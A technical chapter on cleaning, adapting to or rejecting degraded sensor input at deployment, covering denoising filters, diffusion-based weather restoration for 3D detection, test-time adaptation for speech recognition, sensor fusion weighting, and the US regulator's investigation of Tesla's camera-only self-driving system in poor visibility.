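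## Cleaning, adapting to and rejecting degraded input at deployment

A classifier that receives a single image or recording cannot check it against earlier readings, as a tracking filter can. The system can still clean the input before it reaches the network, adapt the network to the input, or reject the input and rely on another sensor or a person. Cleaning and adapting work only if enough signal remains, and glare, fog or dust can leave too little.

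### Median filters

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, usually three by three pixels. If 10% of pixels independently turn white, the output is white only where at least five of the nine pixels in the window have turned white, which happens in about one window in 1,100. If 30% of pixels turn white, it happens in one window in ten.

In Gaussian noise, the 3×3 median filter reduces the standard deviation to 41% of its original value, compared with 33% for a plain average of the nine pixels. It also deletes fine detail such as a distant cable or pole, because a bright line one pixel wide covers only three of the nine pixels in a window and is removed along with the spikes. Replacing only the pixels that differ strongly from their window's median preserves faint texture but still removes the line.

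The filter has to come before any processing that spreads the spikes. If the camera's software has already smeared each spike over a three-by-three block, the centre of the block has nine wrong values in its window and stays wrong. The filter also does not remove an offset that shifts a whole colour channel.

### Learned denoisers on unfamiliar noise

A learned denoiser is fitted to the noise in its training data. Suppose it can only multiply the reading by a constant. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the best constant is 0.8, as in the earlier straight-line example, and it lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.20. If the noise variance then rises to 1, the same denoiser has an error of 0.68, while the best constant for that noise, 0.5, would give 0.50. On clean readings, the denoiser adds an error of 0.04.

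A network can estimate the noise level from the image and adjust, but a change in the type of noise is harder to handle. Under Gaussian noise, a pixel ten standard deviations away from its neighbours is almost certainly part of the picture, so a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise should keep it. If the sensor's noise contains such spikes, the denoiser may smooth everything except them. It may also preserve the slow blotches of coloured noise as if they were shading. Familiarity with the noise mattered in the low-light tests described earlier, where a denoiser trained on real Sony noise did worse on two Canon cameras than one trained on crude simulated noise.

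A denoiser computes the cleaned image from the noisy one, so it adds no information about the scene, and a detector trained directly on noisy images could in principle do as well. The denoiser does encode what clean images look like, and it lets engineers keep a detector they cannot retrain. But its output may be smoother than anything in the detector's training data, so the detector's accuracy on cleaned images is a better test of the denoiser than the images' peak signal-to-noise ratio.

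### Diffusion-based restoration for driving

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, clean the data from both a camera and a laser scanner before combining them. Their system, DiffFusion, restores the image with a diffusion model. During training, the program mixes a clean image $x_c$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_c + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

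As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls and noise makes up more of $x_t$. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$, $t$ and a weather-damaged version of the same image. At deployment, the model starts from noise and removes it in 10 steps, guided by the damaged image.

DiffFusion then looks for objects in the restored image and adds laser points where it finds them, with more points for sparser objects. It keeps every original point, including false returns from the fog. Camera errors also carry over into the laser data. If the camera branch misses a car, the car gets no extra points, and if it detects a car that isn't there, the added points can seem to confirm the detection.

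He and colleagues trained the detectors on clear driving scenes and tested them on simulated weather and on 442 real fog samples from another dataset. These are average precisions for cars:

| Detector | Sensors | Simulated rain | Simulated fog | Simulated sunlight | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv, the baseline | Camera and scanner | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 | 4.3 |
| DiffFusion | Camera and scanner | 60.3 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 31.9 |
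| SECOND | Scanner | 52.6 | 74.1 | 78.3 | 30.5 |
| PV-RCNN | Scanner | 51.6 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 13.8 |

Restoration alone raised the baseline's score to 59.2 in rain and 69.9 in fog, so it accounts for most of the improvement. The rest came from a new module that combines the two sensors. He et al. claim the best performance in all the simulated conditions, but in their table both scanner-only detectors scored higher in fog.

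In real fog, SECOND came within 1.4 points of DiffFusion without a camera or any restoration, so most of DiffFusion's sevenfold improvement over the baseline may come from avoiding the harm that the foggy images did. The real fog scenes also come from a different dataset, and without a score on that dataset's clear scenes, we cannot separate the effect of fog from the effect of new equipment and roads. DiffFusion processes 4.3 frames per second on a high-end graphics card, compared with 6.2 for the baseline. A car on a motorway at 108 kilometres per hour travels 7 metres in the time DiffFusion takes to process one frame.

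Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, restore the features a network computes from a laser scan, rather than the scan itself. Their diffusion model refines these features in three steps, using radar as a guide because fog and snow affect it less. Training rewards refined features in which a clear-weather detector finds the labelled objects and which a separate classifier classifies as clear weather. It needs no matched pairs of clear and degraded scans.

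Li and colleagues trained on clear weather, rain and sleet, and tested on fog, snow and overcast skies. Refining every frame raised bird's-eye-view average precision in these unfamiliar conditions from 66.0 to 72.7. Training on simulated weather transferred less well. On real bad weather, bird's-eye-view average precision was 58.8, against 56.1 for the best competing method, but the stricter score for three-dimensional boxes was 27.3, against 30.0. They also report smaller gains in the heaviest simulated fog and snow, where little of the original structure remains to recover.

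### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

The simplest adaptation is to replace the outdated means and variances in the batch normalisation layers with values measured on the new data, which requires no labels and no training. The new estimate can also be a mixture. For the mean,

$$\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + w\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

A small batch gives a poor estimate of the mean. Suppose the noise has shifted the mean by half a standard deviation and the batch provides four independent values. The stored mean then has a squared error of 0.25 times the variance, and the batch mean has the same squared error on average. Using the batch mean alone is therefore no more accurate, but an equal mixture has half that error on average. Positions within one image tend to have similar activations, so a few images can contain far fewer independent values than pixels.

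The content of the batch matters too. If a channel averages +1 for cars and −1 for everything else, a batch that contains only cars has a mean of +1. Subtracting that mean removes the evidence that they are cars. Consecutive frames from a vehicle are especially prone to this problem because they show nearly the same scene.

Engineers can average over many batches, but the estimate then lags when the noise changes. With a running average that gives each new batch a weight of 0.01, 82% of the old value remains after 20 batches, so a car may drive out of a dust cloud before the network adapts to it. A weight of 0.1 leaves only 12%, but the estimate is then as precise as an average of 19 batches rather than 199.

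### Entropy minimisation

Other methods also change the network's weights. Entropy minimisation adjusts them to make the network more confident. If the network assigns probability $p_k$ to class $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. For two classes, let $z$ be the first class's score minus the second's, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of the first. Gradient descent on the entropy then changes $z$ in proportion to

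$$-\frac{dH}{dz} = z\,p\,(1-p).$$

This has the same sign as $z$, so the method increases the margin of whichever label already scores higher, whether or not that label is correct.

Entropy minimisation can still correct a moderate shift, because all inputs share the same weights, but it can make a severe shift worse. Suppose the clean scores are +2 for the first class and −2 for the second, in equal numbers, and noise adds the same offset to every score. Adaptation can change only the offset. With an offset of 1, the scores are 3 and −1. The inputs with a score of −1 are less certain and have a larger entropy gradient (0.20 against 0.14), so the offset shrinks. With an offset of 2.5, the scores are 4.5 and 0.5, and raising either score lowers its entropy. The offset therefore grows until the network gives every input the first label with near certainty.

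### Reinforcement learning for speech

Fang, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, replace the recogniser's confidence with a score from another model. They adapt Whisper-Tiny, a version of Whisper with 39 million parameters, separately to each recording:

1. Transcribe the recording in the usual way.
2. Insert four adjustable vectors at the start of the text decoder's input and sample four more transcripts with some randomness.
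3. Score each transcript with CLAP, a model that measures how well a text matches a sound.
4. Update the vectors and the recogniser's weights so that transcripts with above-average scores become more probable and those with below-average scores less probable.
5. Transcribe the recording again, then restore the original weights.

If the transcripts score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, for example, the update favours the last, discourages the first and ignores the rest.

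The test added eight kinds of background noise to read speech at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. SUTA and SGEM are earlier methods that rely on the recogniser's own confidence or entropy. The table gives word error rates, in per cent:

| Noise | No adaptation | SUTA | SGEM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babble | 36.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 | 31.4 |
| Copy machine | 39.4 | 43.5 | 35.0 | 34.7 |
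| Munching | 30.0 | 34.1 | 34.4 | 25.9 |
| Neighbours | 40.8 | 33.8 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Shutting door | 23.1 | 22.9 | 19.5 | 22.3 |
| Average of all eight | 32.7 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 28.6 |

The new method lowered the error rate for all eight kinds of noise, whereas SUTA raised it for three of them. The new method also took less time, at 0.72 seconds per recording compared with 1.69 for SUTA.

Self-reinforcing errors were clear in the 100 recordings with Gaussian noise on which Whisper-Tiny was most confident. Its error rate on these was 83.6%, compared with an average of 45.1% in Gaussian noise at 10 decibels. SUTA raised the rate to 122.4%, while SGEM lowered it to 63.0% and the new method to 45.2%. The rate may have exceeded 100% because the recogniser repeated phrases and became more certain with each repetition.

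The external score comes from CLAP, which receives the same noisy recording, and its rank correlation with the word error rate was only −0.43. Fang and colleagues did not test the simpler option of choosing the transcript with the highest CLAP score, so the benefit of updating the weights is uncertain. Restoring the weights after each recording stops errors from accumulating but prevents the recogniser from learning persistent background noise.

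Another option is to use a larger model. In Gaussian noise, Whisper-Base, with 74 million parameters, had an error rate of 40.3% without adaptation. Adapting the smaller Whisper-Tiny gave 36.7%, and adapting Whisper-Base gave 33.4%. The experiment did not include the much larger versions of Whisper, which might need adaptation less.

### When the signal is lost

Glare, fog and dust are losses of signal more than additive noise. A camera image taken through fog is approximately

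$$y = ts + (1-t)a + n,$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the light that survives the journey and $a$ is the brightness of the fog. In fog with an optical range of 50 metres, $t$ is 5% for a car 50 metres away and 0.25% at 100 metres. Two surfaces that differ by 200 grey levels in clear air then differ by 10 levels at 50 metres and by half a level at 100 metres. Subtracting the fog and dividing by $t$ restores the contrast, but at 100 metres it also multiplies the noise by 400.

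In strong glare, a saturated pixel has the same value whatever lies behind it, so neither filtering nor re-estimating statistics can recover the object from that pixel. A diffusion model can fill the gap with something plausible, such as an empty road, which is dangerous if the glare hides an obstacle.

A monitor that measures noise may miss degradation such as fog, because a foggy image is smoother than a clear one. Better warning signs include falling contrast, large saturated areas, landmarks missing from their mapped positions, and disagreement with another sensor. High confidence from the main network is poor evidence that the input is clean, as Whisper-Tiny's confident errors show.

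### Detecting degradation and changing the weights

Li and colleagues use their weather classifier as a detector of this kind. If it classifies a laser scan as clear weather with enough confidence, the system skips the diffusion model to save time. They report that this routing is 99.8% accurate. But the routing reduced the gain in unfamiliar weather from 6.7 points to 4.9, which would be surprising if nearly all of those frames had gone to the diffusion model. The detector probably mistook some unfamiliar conditions for clear weather, and the accuracy figure may come from an easier mix of frames. Average processing time fell only from 71 to 60 milliseconds, compared with 30 without refinement.

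Once a system knows that a sensor has degraded, it can give that sensor less weight. If two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors of variance $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the best weight for the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{1/\sigma_1^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

If a camera's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre and a radar's has 2 metres, inverse-variance weighting gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined standard deviation is 0.9 metres. If fog raises the camera's standard deviation to 10 metres and the weights stay the same, the combined figure is 8 metres, four times that of the radar alone. Recomputing the weights lowers it to 1.96 metres. Ignoring the camera entirely would give 2 metres, so nearly all the improvement comes from no longer relying on it.

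That calculation assumes the camera still returns a distance. In fog, the camera may fail to detect a car at all, and the system must treat this as missing information, not as evidence of an empty road. DiffFusion's combining module learns its weights from data and added 1.1 points in simulated rain and 3.5 in simulated fog. The module also corrects misalignment between the sensors, so these gains do not measure the effect of weighting alone.

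### Handing over in time

If no other sensor can take over, the system has to slow down, stop or hand control to a person. A driver travelling at 90 kilometres per hour who reacts in 2 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 102 metres to stop. In fog where objects become visible at 50 metres, a warning triggered by the car ahead comes too late, so the system has to react to the fog before any obstacle appears.

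A detector sensitive enough to warn early also raises false alarms. If it checks the image ten times a second and wrongly reports degradation in one check in 10,000, the driver gets a false warning about every 17 minutes. Waiting for several seconds of consistent evidence would reduce the false alarms, but the car travels 25 metres every second.

### The US investigation of Tesla's camera system

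Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that detects the road ahead with cameras alone and requires driver supervision. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in poor visibility, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust.

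NHTSA had identified nine crashes by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that six additional crashes are under review.

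The upgrade is a step that the regulator must complete before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains. It is not a finding that the cars are defective. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, but the nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because crash reports omit the occasions on which FSD detected fog and warned the driver in time. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

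Tesla introduced software to detect degraded vision when it began removing radar from its system in mid-2021. It started work on an update in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator. Tesla estimated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them.

Tesla has publicly defended its camera-only design. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR". An extra sensor can do this if the system gives it the wrong weight or matches its echoes to the wrong objects. But if the weights are correct and the sensors' errors are independent, the extra sensor cannot make the combined estimate worse, and it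 helps most when the camera fails.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If this means that the network receives raw sensor values, it could avoid losses in later image processing, but it could not restore detail in saturated pixels or light that fog had scattered away. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the feature or which cars had it.

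On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which still refers to an "alleged defect". The agency asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, how soon an alert follows, and how much time then passes before the system disengages. It also requests counts of correct and false detections, and the reasons for a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The request covers monthly mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, so a crash rate for fog or glare would still be hard to calculate.

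The letter also lists public statements for Tesla to confirm or correct. They include Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post saying FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla's website, by contrast, states that drivers must actively supervise the system.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A timeline published in October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), includes no recall or defect finding from this investigation. It also omits the July letter, so it is not evidence that Tesla failed to reply. The article describes a 13 October crash in which a Tesla entered a closed section of a Californian motorway and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or established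 that poor visibility contributed, but a sleeping driver could not have responded to even an early visual warning.
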